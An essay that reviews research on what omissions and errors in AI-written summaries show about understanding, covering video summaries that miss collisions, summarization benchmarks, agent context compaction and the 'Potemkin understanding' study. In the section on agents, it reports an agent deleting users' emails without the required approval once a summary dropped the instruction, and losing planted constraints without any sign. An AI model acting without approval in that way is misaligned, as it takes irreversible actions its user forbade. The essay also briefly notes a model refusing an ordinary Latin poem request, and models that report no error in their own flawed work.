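A small test suggests that newer systems still leave things out. For *Loss by Omission* (The Digital Orientalist, 2026), Edward Ross asked ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Microsoft's M365 Copilot to summarize the first book of the *Milindapañha*, a Buddhist text in which the Greek king Milinda debates the monk Nagasena. ChatGPT left out the two men's connection in a past life, a common and important pattern in Buddhist stories. Copilot left out most of the narrative and added background from 13 other sources.

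All three also omitted a female follower who appears in section 30. She is unnamed and not a central character, but she is the only woman in the work who takes an active part in the story. Ross then gave Copilot its own summary and asked it to list everything important it had left out. Copilot correctly replied that the summary "captures the theme but omits almost all narrative substance", but still didn't mention the woman.

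Ross worries that models trained mostly on Western material will repeatedly drop what matters in other traditions. Three summaries of one text are too few to establish that, and many people asked for a short summary would also leave out an unnamed minor character. The systems also received a link rather than the text, so they may not have read every section. Copilot's list is more interesting because it shows that Copilot could identify many of its own omissions. A complete inability to recognize that the narrative mattered therefore doesn't explain why the first summary left it out.

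### Nineteen summaries without the collision

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (September 2026) collected 20 machine summaries of short clips in which a car hits a pedestrian, and 19 of the summaries left out the collision. Nobody could dispute that the collision belonged in them, whereas people can easily disagree about whether a summary should include a minor character.

A person who watched such a clip and described only the street and the traffic would almost certainly have missed the impact. A model that gave the same description may also have failed to detect the collision. But it may have detected it and ranked other details higher, as models do when they give too much space to the endings of novels, or avoided mentioning it because its training discourages descriptions of violence.

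The simplest explanation is that the impact was missing from the frames the model received. Video models often work from a sample of frames. If a model receives one frame per second and the impact lasts half a second, there is an even chance that no frame shows it, and the model has to infer what happened from the frames before and after. Models also seem to depend heavily on words, and a few seconds of street footage may contain no speech. *LVSum*, a benchmark from Apple, has 72 videos averaging 16 minutes, with up to ten human summaries of each. In its tests, transcripts improved machine summaries much more than the images alone did.

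Some models fail even when asked directly about the danger. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes a clip in which a pedestrian steps in front of a car at night. When asked what was dangerous, InternVL3.5, a large model, described a cyclist crossing the road. It apparently detected something in the way but misidentified it. Selection can't explain this error, because the question already specified what to look for.

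Another example is harder to classify. The model GLM-4.1V-Thinking described a clip of a car driving into the side of a tram as a "near-collision" involving several vehicles. The researchers attribute this to poor vision, but a model that detected the impact and hedged its description might have written the same thing. Both examples illustrate failures, so they can't show how often models answer such questions correctly.

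Caution is a plausible explanation because companies restrict what their models may describe. Ross reports that Google's rules for Gemini cover violence and gore. Ross also describes a case where a restriction seems to have removed a fact without any notice. In September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to write a Latin poem about a *porne*, an ancient Greek word for a prostitute, and said that it would not produce sexual content. It did write a Greek poem about a *hetaira*, another kind of sex worker, but presented her only as an entertainer. Unlike a refusal, this omission is noticeable only to readers who already know the subject.

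All of these explanations predict the omission, so the count of 19 out of 20 can't distinguish between them. But they make different predictions about what happens when someone asks again.

| What went wrong | Plain request for a summary | "What is the most dangerous moment?" | The same question, from a security operator who needs to know about accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not detect the collision | Leaves it out | Misses it or guesses | Misses it or guesses |
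| It ranked other details higher | Leaves it out | Reports it | Reports it |
| It avoided describing violence | Leaves it out | May be vague or decline | More likely to report it |

The last column is close to a prompt that researchers have used. In *What Helps Language-Model Agents Review Violent Video?* (2026), the prompt describes the system as assisting a security operator who wants to know about fights, shootings, car accidents and similar events. The system has to answer yes or no, give the times in seconds, and in some versions list the evidence behind its answer, which may include descriptions of the video at four-second intervals, detected objects and sounds. If a system answers "no" to a clip of a crash, a researcher can check whether any of the descriptions mentioned the crash, and so tell whether the system discounted evidence it had or the failure came before the reasoning.

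### What a bad summary proves

A bad summary is strong evidence of a failure to understand only if people and models that do understand rarely write bad summaries. As a made-up example, suppose models summarize 100 clips and detect the collision in 50. If they mention it in 90% of the cases where they detect it, and never otherwise, they leave it out of 55 summaries, including 5 where they detected it. An omission then lowers the probability that the model detected the collision from 50% to about 9%.

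Now suppose that caution leads the models to leave out 80% of the collisions they detect. Of the 90 summaries that don't mention a collision, 40 come from a model that detected it. An omission lowers the probability that the model detected the collision only to 44%, so it is very weak evidence that the model missed it.

The results on scientific papers show that such influences can be large. The instruction to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled DeepSeek's share of generalized conclusions, though it can hardly have made DeepSeek worse at reading abstracts. Peters and Chin-Yee also found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, and changing it doesn't alter what the model has learned.

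Training may have similar effects. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of the answers, and Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters prefer confident, broadly useful statements to careful and complicated ones. A model could then learn to leave out a study's limits even if it can identify them, so a bad summary may reflect what raters rewarded. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a preview, overgeneralized less than most of the other new models. One preview model is thin evidence, and the explanation remains a guess.

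When a summary leaves out a point, a researcher can ask the model about it. After Llama 3.3 called dulaglutide effective and safe, a researcher could ask how long the trial lasted and whether the drug affected body mass. If the model answered "26 weeks" and "no", it could extract both facts but had left them out of the summary. If it answered wrongly, the problem would not be limited to the summary's wording. Peters and Chin-Yee scored only the summaries, so their study can't distinguish between these cases.

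In the second collision example, an examiner could ask "What happens to the pedestrian?" about each of the 90 clips whose summary left out the collision. Suppose the models answer correctly in 36 of the 40 cases where they detected the collision, and guess correctly in 5 of the other 50. A correct answer then raises the probability that the model detected the collision from 44% to 88%, and a wrong one lowers it to 8%. The answers are better evidence of detection than the summaries because the question removes most of the model's choice about what to mention.

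A question has to be specific without giving the answer away. "Does the car hit the pedestrian?" suggests that the answer is yes, and a model that always answers yes will be right about every collision. Asking the same question about clips in which the car stops in time would show whether a model does this. A question can also be too broad, as when Ross asked Copilot what was missing. Copilot listed only what it ranked as important, so its failure to mention the woman in section 30 is as hard to interpret as her absence from the summary. Asking what happens in that section would have been more informative.

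An examiner can ask a broad question and then a specific one, as *EgoProbe* (2026) does to test how well models remember long videos from a wearable camera. A model that fails the broad question has lost the event, while one that passes it but fails the specific question has kept the event and lost a detail. In a related test with single questions, the model StreamForest answered 43% correctly when a video contained one relevant event, but only 31% when it contained three or more that could be confused. Models' wrong answers came from the similar events more often than chance would predict. Unlike an omission, such a mistake shows that the model has retained something about the video.

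False statements in a summary are usually stronger evidence of misunderstanding than omissions are. A word limit, a cautious company or a different view of the reader's needs can explain why a summary leaves out a collision, but not why it calls a pedestrian a cyclist. Even so, such an error is evidence only about that one clip or paper. ChatGPT Plus described a correlation as a cause in summaries of new studies but still summarized review articles well.

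A model that correctly answers a direct question about the collision has shown that it can detect one when prompted, but it may not have done so while writing the summary. It can normally still consult the text or video when asked, and the question tells it where to look. A pupil asked about a paragraph may likewise go back and understand it for the first time.

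## Answering questions from the summary alone

If a reader who has only the summary correctly answers questions about the source, the summary must have conveyed the information, unless the reader already knew the answers. Asking the summary's writer follow-up questions tests the writer instead, and the writer can usually go back to the source before answering.

Suppose we ask such a reader whether the migraine drug is likely to help a 70-year-old. With the good summary, the reader will answer no. With the summary that drops the exception, the reader can't tell and may well guess yes. With the summary that reverses the exception, the reader will confidently and wrongly answer yes, even though that summary has a high ROUGE score.

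Researchers have scored summaries in this way for decades. In early versions, people answered comprehension questions from either a full text or a machine's extract of it, and the researchers compared their marks. By about 2020, one model could write the questions and another could answer them from both the summary and the source. The score was the share of answers that agreed. This method detects when a summary reverses an exception, but the scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. No summary of the migraine report would score well if most questions were about how many patients took part and when they felt sick.

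Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude cut 2,000 facts about how strongly drugs bind to their targets down to 3,000 characters, then asked it about individual facts. Using the summary, the model answered 40% of the questions correctly and, for the rest, said that it lacked the information instead of inventing an answer. The summary is unlikely to have held 40% of all the facts, since 800 facts in 3,000 characters would leave fewer than four characters for each. The questions may have favoured facts that the summary kept, or the model may have been able to answer some without it. Asking the same questions without the summary would have helped to settle this.

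### Sufficiency, length and loss

A summary is sufficient for a task if also having the source would not improve performance. A full copy of the source meets this definition for every task, so the test is informative only when the summary has to be short.

Whether a summary is sufficient also depends on the task. Suppose one office moved a meeting from Monday to Friday, and another moved one from Tuesday to Friday. "The meeting is on Friday" is sufficient for anyone who wants to know when to turn up. But if both offices cancel the change, the meetings go back to Monday and Tuesday, and nobody can work out either day from the summary. Zhang (2026), in *Correct Now, Insufficient Later*, built pairs of artificial event logs on this pattern. Given a memory that kept only the latest values, a DeepSeek model correctly answered all 96 questions about the current state but only 32 of 96 after an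 update that made older facts matter. When the memory also kept the older facts, the model answered all 96 correctly in both cases.

How short a sufficient summary can be therefore depends on what people will ask. Take a record of 100 tosses of a fair coin.

| Question | Bits needed to be sure of answering it |
|---|---|
| Were there more heads than tails? | 1 |
| How many heads were there? | 7 |
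| How did toss number 38, or any other toss, land? | 100 |

Seven bits are enough for the second question because they can distinguish 128 totals and only 101 are possible. For the third question, no summary shorter than 100 bits can guarantee every toss. If the writer has 20 bits and records the first 20 tosses, a reader who guesses the other 80 will get about 60 of the 100 right. With 50 bits, the reader will get about 75 right. A cleverer code would do better. This calculation counts the errors as loss, whereas a description length includes the bits needed to list the exceptions.

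In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen rate is as long as the shortest message that would let a reader answer equally well when only the reader knows the question. With this result, we can separate the loss that a length limit forces on any writer from the loss a better writer would have avoided. The researchers gave Anthropic's summarizing service a list of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether a given item was on the list. Readers of the summary did little better than guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard way of storing such lists compactly, made far fewer errors at the same size, so the length limit can't explain the failure.

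Language models also adjust the length of their summaries very little to the amount of material. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) gave four open models inputs of about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens. Over that 48-fold increase, the average summary grew only about threefold, from 981 tokens to 3,015, and so fell from nearly half the length of the source to 3%. Repeated requests on the same long input often produced summaries that differed considerably in length and content.

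### Summaries written for a known question

*Highlight-Then-Summarize*, from September 2026, reports strong results for short summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received each question and its document, but not the correct answer, and wrote a summary. The documents averaged about 15,000 tokens and the summaries 460. Two other models then answered the questions from the document, the summary, or both.

| Reader | Document alone | Summary alone | Both |
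|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 72.6% | 93.0% | 96.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 97.4% | 94.5% |

Both readers did better with a summary about 3% as long as the document than with the document itself. By the definition above, the summaries were sufficient for Opus, which gained nothing from having the document as well, but not quite for Flash. This comparison is uncertain, however, because it may depend on only a few answers. The percentages fit a test of 200 questions, only 23 of them about documents longer than 40,000 tokens. If so, Opus's drop from 97.4% to 94.5% would come from two answers in that group of 23, and Flash's gain from having the document as well would come from four answers overall. Flash's improvement from 72.6% to 93.0% is much more reliable because it would reflect about 40 answers.

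Flash also wrote its own summaries in a separate pass, then answered using both the summary and the document. With summaries averaging 140 tokens, it scored 69.3%, slightly below its score with the document alone. It scored 77.8% with 600 tokens and 85.9% with 1,040. No stronger model was involved, so Flash must have gained from organizing the material before answering. A longer summary also lets a model do more reasoning before it answers, and the experiment doesn't show whether other written reasoning of the same length would have helped as much.

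The main caveat is that the summarizer had the question in every case, so it could easily put the answer in the summary. In the summaries that the researchers built to train their own models, one question is whether a manual classifies using oven cleaner on a non-stick coating as a warning, a caution or a note, and the summary includes the answer, "caution". Another question is about the percentage change in a company's cash flow, and a trained model's summary includes the finished calculation, 83%. A reader can copy out either answer with very little understanding of cooking appliances or accounts.

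If Sonnet had written only its answer each time, Flash could have matched Sonnet's score by repeating that answer. The 93.0% may therefore mostly measure how well Sonnet answers questions about long documents. Sonnet's score when it answered directly would help to check this, but the published results don't include it.

### Summaries written before the question

People usually write summaries without knowing exactly what their readers will want to know. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026) divides methods for shortening a model's input mainly by whether they take the question into account.

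Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, measured how well text shortened with one question in mind answers other questions. They used 300 paragraphs, each with at least three questions, and treated one question as known and the rest as hidden. In one example, a model selected sentences from a seven-sentence account of Pushkin's early life to answer whether he was a published and recognized author. It kept the first two, which are about his first poem and his reputation. Someone who read only those sentences could not say what happened to Pushkin in 1820, when the government transferred him from the capital.

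The researchers also had two models, qwen3.8-flash and gpt-6.1-sol, write summaries a quarter as long as the paragraphs. When the models wrote for the known question, a third model reading only the summaries scored 88.5% and 89.2% on it, about the same as with the full text. On the hidden questions, these summaries did no better than paragraphs with sentences deleted at random, and qwen3.8-flash's did slightly worse. When the models wrote for unknown questions, their summaries beat random deletion by 7.6 and 10.9 points, but even with the better set, the reader scored roughly 79% on hidden questions, compared with 89% with the full text.

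So a summary can be almost perfect for one question and no better than cutting the text at random for the next. This makes the Highlight-Then-Summarize result much weaker evidence that Sonnet understood the documents as a whole, though it is still fair evidence that Sonnet could find and combine what a particular question required.

The loss can be much larger than 10 points when later questions need exact details. In *LatentPress* (2026), smaller models used summaries of a user's past conversations to answer questions about them. Their accuracy was only 2% to 4% on questions about times and dates and on questions that combined several conversations, because the summaries had left out the facts. They did well when the correct answer was that the user had never mentioned the subject, but a reader with hardly any information can also get those questions right.

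A short text can be enough when the writer knows what will matter. In a game described in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026), a model won 97.8% of the time with its full history and 98% to 100% of the time with a note of about 47 tokens, written by a process that knew what would matter later. The model did worse with ordinary notes, and the shortfall grew over the first ten or so times it rewrote them.

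### Agents that continue from their own summaries

AI agents carry out long tasks by repeatedly calling a language model and acting on its output. They now depend on summaries of this kind. As an agent works, its record of messages, files and results grows towards the limit of what the model can take in. *RECAP* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the agent writes a "handoff summary" of its progress, main observations and a possible next step. This summary replaces most of the record. When the record nears the limit again, the agent summarizes the old summary along with everything added since.

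Coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code keep the full record in storage but normally work from the summary. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarizing an 800,000-token session again for a single request would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

Agents can do surprisingly well under these conditions. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that kept their full history with agents that restarted from a summary whenever the conversation reached a set length, between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. Across six benchmarks, including repairing software and answering questions from several articles, summarizing changed Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by −3.7 to +5.6 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by −3.3 to +4.4. When the agents summarized after every action, Opus 4.5 scored 70.2% on a set of 500 software repairs, compared with 70.0% with its full history,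 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4%, compared with 84.4%.

An agent's test results are stronger evidence about its summary than a reader's rating. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), people preferred a model's simplified version for "Understanding" in 73 of 92 judgments. These judgments show which version people found easier to follow, but someone can find a text clear and still take away something false. An agent has to act on its summary, and a program then runs the repaired software against tests the agent hasn't seen. A summary that read well but left out which file contained the fault would not help the agent pass. The agent also can't fit the summary to one question, because it isn't yet clear exactly what its later steps will require.

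Success still doesn't show that the summary was sufficient, because an agent can often look up what it has lost. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, gave agents planning tasks and removed the older parts of their history. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of the tasks, compared with 80% with its full history, a difference that could easily be chance. But its average number of look-up calls rose from 21.0 to 63.9. A summary of the same length that preserved the facts avoided most of the extra calls, so the missing facts, rather than the shortening itself, caused most of them. In a second environment, where the agent could see the relevant state directly, look-ups did not rise sharply. Belcak and colleagues found that their agents generally did no more work overall after summarizing, which suggests that repeated look-ups explain little of their result.

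Some information lost from a summary doesn't affect the task at all. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it, "don't act until I tell you to." In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its history was summarized. Afterwards, prompted only to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction, but in only 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

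In larger tests, summaries and other shortened histories kept only 17% of such standing instructions on average. Two simple methods kept almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept from 7% to 98%, depending on the setting. Zahn and Chana found that losses build up with each round of summarizing. They planted 20 constraints in a long conversation about a software project, such as a rule to use only European data centres. Of these, 91% survived one round, 62% survived two, and 46% survived three. The model kept working and gave no sign that anything was missing.

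By the usual measure, an agent that deletes the right spam without permission has succeeded. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) also points out that someone who sees only the summary can't tell that an instruction is missing. A tester therefore has to compare the summary with the original or check directly for the lost instruction. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of the instructions by having a separate program extract them and attach them to the summary, so the instructions were not especially hard to recognize. The summarizers had been asked to keep the task going, and they mostly kept what helped with that.

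### The writer's share and the reader's

A reader's success with a summary may be due to the writer's understanding or the reader's own. If a logician rebuilt the soundness proof from a one-sentence summary that the student had memorized without understanding, her success would show her own grasp of logic, not the student's. A beginner would probably fail to rebuild the proof even from a summary the logician wrote, and that failure would be no reason to doubt that the logician understood it.

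He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, tried to separate the summarizer's effect from the reader's by changing one model at a time. On questions about patients' medical records, replacing a small summarizer with one several times larger raised accuracy by 60%. Replacing a 70-billion-parameter reader with one of 405 billion raised it by no more than 12%. The summarizer seems to have mattered more, but the readers compared were already large, and the summarizers were given the questions. In 36% of the summarizers' errors, the summary contained a wrong answer, so much of the reasoning had happened before the reader received the summary.

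The results from Highlight-Then-Summarize fit this explanation. Opus beat Flash by 16.4 points when both read the documents, but by only 4.4 when both read Sonnet's summaries. In writing the summaries, Sonnet had already done most of the work that Opus does better than Flash. When a summary is written before the question is known, the reader probably has more left to do and should get a larger share of the credit.

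A reader may also answer correctly without using the summary. In one of Yao and colleagues' tests, on long personal conversations, a model with no record of the conversations chose the right answer from four options 81.4% of the time. If a summary had raised that score to 90%, it would have eliminated less than half of the model's errors. With harder options, the model still scored 60.2% without any record, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

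An experimenter can allow for all this by using the same reader for every summary, subtracting the reader's score without a summary, and asking questions the writers didn't see. Even then, the result measures how much useful information reached the reader, and a writer can supply that without understanding. In the test on short paragraphs, Yao and colleagues included LLMLingua-2, a program that shortens a text by deleting individual words and isn't given any questions. It tends to drop words such as "the" and "of" first, which leaves fragments instead of normal sentences. Readers scored 4.5 and 1.3 points higher on the hidden questions with these fragments than with the two language models' summaries.

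The program's advantage did not carry over to recordings of customer-service agents, where later steps needed exact order and product numbers. There it did not detectably beat random deletion. A model that chose which parts of the record the next step needed beat the program by 22 points.

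## Defining a concept correctly and failing to apply it

A definition is about the shortest summary an idea can have. If a pupil says that a haiku is a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables, most teachers would take it as a sign that the pupil knows what a haiku is. They could check by asking the pupil to write one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of check on language models, which often failed to apply concepts they had defined correctly. The researchers named the pattern after Potemkin villages, fake fronts with nothing behind them.

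### Thirty-two concepts and three ways to use them

The researchers chose 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme; 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy; and 9 ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and accepted 94.2% of them. To pass, a definition of a Shakespearean sonnet, for example, had to give both the rhyme scheme and the metre.

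The models then had to use the concepts. In the classifying task, they decided whether an example fitted a concept. In the generating task, they wrote a new example that met extra conditions, such as using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing section.

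GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave it a four-line poem with the last word of the third line missing. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out", and "about" would have worked. GPT-4o chose "soft". When the researchers asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

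GPT-4o could therefore state the rule and judge the rhyme, but didn't combine the two when it filled the gap. Its choice doesn't look random, because "soft" sounds more like "frost" and "lost", which end the two lines it was not supposed to match.

The table shows how often, on average, the seven models failed to apply a concept they had defined correctly. Guessing on the classification task would give an error rate of 50%.

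| Concepts | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, so a correct definition gave very little evidence of what a model could do. After a correct definition, they generated a correct example 60% of the time. Across all definitions, right or wrong, they must have generated a correct example at least 57% of the time (94.2% of 60%). Knowing that a definition was correct therefore raised the chance of a correct example by no more than three or four percentage points.

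### Why a few exam questions are enough for people

Mancoridis and colleagues explain the result by looking at how exams work. No exam can cover every possible haiku, but a few questions are enough to test whether a person understands haiku, because people misunderstand ideas in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines should have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

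The researchers call a set of questions a "keystone" if only a person with the correct view of a concept would answer them all correctly, and if no question in the set is superfluous. Suppose, for simplicity, that people hold only three views of the haiku: the correct one, the belief that its lines have five, eight and five syllables, and the belief that any three short lines will do. An examiner shows them a poem with the 5-8-5 pattern. Both mistaken groups would accept it as a haiku, so anyone who rejects it must hold the correct view, which makes this single question a keystone.

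If a system might sort poems in any way at all, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways it could sort ten poems into haikus and other poems. Seeing it reject the 5-8-5 poem rules out half of these, but only one of the remaining 512 is correct.

An exam that works for people also works for a model if the model can misunderstand the concept only in ways that people do. Otherwise, the model may pass the exam and still have the concept wrong.

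This reasoning is valid, but its premise about people is too strong. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorize definitions to pass exams, as the logic student memorized his proof. Other people can give good examples of a concept but can't define it. It would be enough to assume that people who can define a concept can usually apply it, and more often than models can. But Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, so nobody knows how large the difference is. They rely on selected mistakes that, in their judgement, a person who understood the concept would not make.

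### Misunderstanding or careless execution

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying from about 28% to the published 55% so that guessing would count as 100%. This scale is legitimate but easy to misread. The LessWrong critique reasonably objects to the doubling, but it also halves the rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled.

Some tasks also required much more than understanding the concept. For Pareto optimality, where nobody can gain without someone else losing, a model had to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes. A person who understood the idea could still get this wrong at the first attempt. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 9% of the game theory examples but failed 63% of the time when it had to generate one, which suggests that the extra conditions caused many of the failures.

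The answer key was a problem for psychological biases. The models wrote good examples, but they often disagreed with psychologists when labelling 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists labelled each post and the majority view counted as correct, so some of the models' errors may be on posts where the psychologists disagreed with each other.

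In another of the researchers' tests, nine models each wrote five true and five false examples of every concept, then judged their own examples in a separate query. They contradicted themselves 11% of the time on average, with GPT-4o at 32% and o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, at under 2%. A difficult answer key can't explain GPT-4o's contradictions, because the test compared the model's answers only with each other and used no outside judges.

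The errors also seem to be scattered across concepts. If a model fully understood half the concepts and guessed at the rest, five correct yes-or-no answers about one concept would raise the probability that the model understood it from 50% to 97%, because a guesser gets all five right only once in 32 attempts. But when Mancoridis and colleagues required several correct classifications as well as a correct definition, performance on ten further questions improved only modestly. Scattered errors fit the researchers' diagnosis that the models' grasp of each concept is incoherent, but they also fit a model that has the right concept and often makes mistakes in applying it.

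Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, offer a way to combine these diagnoses. They argue that a language model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, which can support or override one another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, for example, one pathway estimates that the answer is about 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. On this view, GPT-4o might contain a sound mechanism for tracking rhymes that was overridden by a cruder one when it chose "soft". Its correct explanation would then have some understanding behind it. But Queloz and Beckmann agree that success at explaining something is a poor guide to a model's other abilities, whereas in people these abilities usually go together.

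### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the original test with 2026 models. Several other studies compare stating a rule with following it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, gave models records of rock-paper-scissors games in which some players chose each move by a simple rule based on the opponent's previous move. The models had to identify the players and, in one test, predict the next move. After identifying a player correctly, GPT-5-mini predicted the right move 70% of the time and GPT-5 about 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 67% in its ordinary mode and 97% in its reasoning mode.

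Since the same model did so much better when it reasoned first, much of the gap on simple rules probably comes from execution. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) supports this. In a game about competing in a market, GPT-4.1-mini described the right strategy in 37 of 135 cases and carried it out in one. GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, described it about as often but carried it out in 20. Reasoning does not always prevent these failures, though. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before answering, but it failed 52% of the editing tasks in the original study, and no other model had a higher failure rate.

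*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this problem the "knowing-doing gap" and describes a workaround. The model writes its method as a program, which a computer then runs. If the result is correct, the method was sound and the model's difficulty was in carrying it out.

More careful execution doesn't help a model that has chosen the wrong method. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) describes "trap" problems, in which the researchers changed one condition so that the usual method no longer applied. Reasoning narrowed the gap between ordinary and altered problems for every model but never closed it. On one problem, seven of the nine configurations tested gave exactly the wrong answer the researchers had predicted from the usual method. These models did the calculation accurately but didn't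 notice it was the wrong one, which is much better evidence of misunderstanding than a bad rhyme.

The study also found that a model correctly labelled a quantity as the average over a layer, then, in the same piece of work, used it in the calculation as if it were a flow through the surface.

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) reports that familiar methods caused similar trouble for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models read everyday descriptions of imaginary worlds, worked out the laws and made predictions from them. In one world, force equals mass times velocity, so an object stops as soon as nobody pushes it. Six of 15 attempts passed in that world, and six of 15 passed in a world that followed Aristotle's physics. None of 15 passed in a more complicated invented world, where the models almost always predicted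 the right direction of change but often calculated its size with the laws of ordinary physics.

To pass, a model also had to find and state the laws correctly, so the failure rates overstate how often models misapplied a law they had right. A trained physicist might also slip back into ordinary physics. Still, when the models reviewed their own work, they reported no error in at least two-thirds of the attempts that contained one.

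The gap has therefore narrowed on simple rules that a model only has to follow carefully. At least in the models of mid-2026, it remained on problems where a familiar method gives a plausible but wrong answer. Newer models have since replaced those.

### Right answers by the wrong route

A correct application can also mislead an examiner, because there may be an easier way to reach the answer. *SCOP* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document which states that Thomas Nabbes wrote the play *Hannibal and Scipio* and, a few sentences later, that Thomas went to Exeter College. A careful reader needs both sentences to work out where the play's author studied. But the document names only one college, so a model could answer correctly without identifying who wrote the play.

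Xiao and colleagues tested five skills separately. Models had to find the one sentence that answers a question, combine several sentences, put missing sentences back in place, match subheadings to parts of a text, and pick out its key sentences. The last three are steps towards writing a summary. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two open models averaged 94% on finding one sentence, 37% on combining several, and 31% on the three summary skills.

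When a question required evidence from several sentences, the models gave the right answer but cited the wrong sentences in 13% to 23% of cases, compared with 2% to 5% when one sentence was enough. A marker who checked only the answers would have given full credit in all of these cases.

These figures only roughly measure how often the models' reasoning was flawed, because a model that cited one sentence too many counted as wrong, and the sentences a model cites may not be the ones it used. The models also had to match a reference list of key sentences exactly, and did so 10% to 22% of the time. People might not do much better, since readers in Kryściński and colleagues' study agreed little about what mattered in a news article.

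### People who know the words

People can also know the words without being able to apply them. *The People versus Behavioral Science* describes interviews by Andrea diSessa with people who were familiar with force and gravity. Their explanations of what happens during a toss differed substantially from the scientific one.

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people are often unaware of such gaps. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings were lower after they tried to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

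The illusion was stronger for mechanisms than for capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. People seem to know fairly well whether they can retell a story, but not whether they can explain a machine. According to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, this may be because they confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works.

Part of the drop in ratings may reflect a general loss of confidence rather than gaps that people discovered in their knowledge of a particular device. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining something unrelated also exposes the illusion.

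These experiments measured how well people believed they understood things, so they can't supply the human comparison that Mancoridis and colleagues' study lacks. But they do suggest why asking for an explanation tests people better than it tests language models. A person who doesn't know how a zipper works usually gets stuck while explaining it, but a model can produce a fluent explanation of almost anything.

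Readers of machine summaries may be prone to the same illusion. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people partly believe they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI system, and predicts that the illusion will grow as access gets easier.

### Asking the writer to apply the summary

An examiner can set the author of a summary the same three tasks. If the author wrote the good summary of the migraine trial, which keeps the exception for patients over 65, the examiner could describe several patients and ask which of them the trial suggests the drug would help. She could also ask the author to describe a patient it would probably not help, or to change one fact about a 70-year-old with migraine so that the trial supports giving the drug.

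She could also test the writer with a 40-year-old patient whose headaches come from a head injury. The summary uses the word "headaches", but the trial included only people with migraine. A writer who recommends the drug for this patient has remembered the result but not the conditions under which it holds.

One question is rarely enough to tell whether a writer understands the report. Suppose a writer who understands it answers 95% of such questions correctly, and a writer who doesn't understand it answers 72% correctly, which is the models' overall accuracy at classifying. If their errors are independent, the writer who understands has a 77% chance of answering five questions correctly and the other has a 19% chance, for a likelihood ratio of about 4. With ten questions, the chances fall to 60% and 4%, and the ratio rises to 16.

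When a writer gives a wrong answer, the examiner should ask them to check it. A writer who then corrects it probably understood the trial and slipped, as GPT-4o may have done with "soft". A writer who defends the answer and makes the same mistake about the next patient more likely misunderstood the trial.
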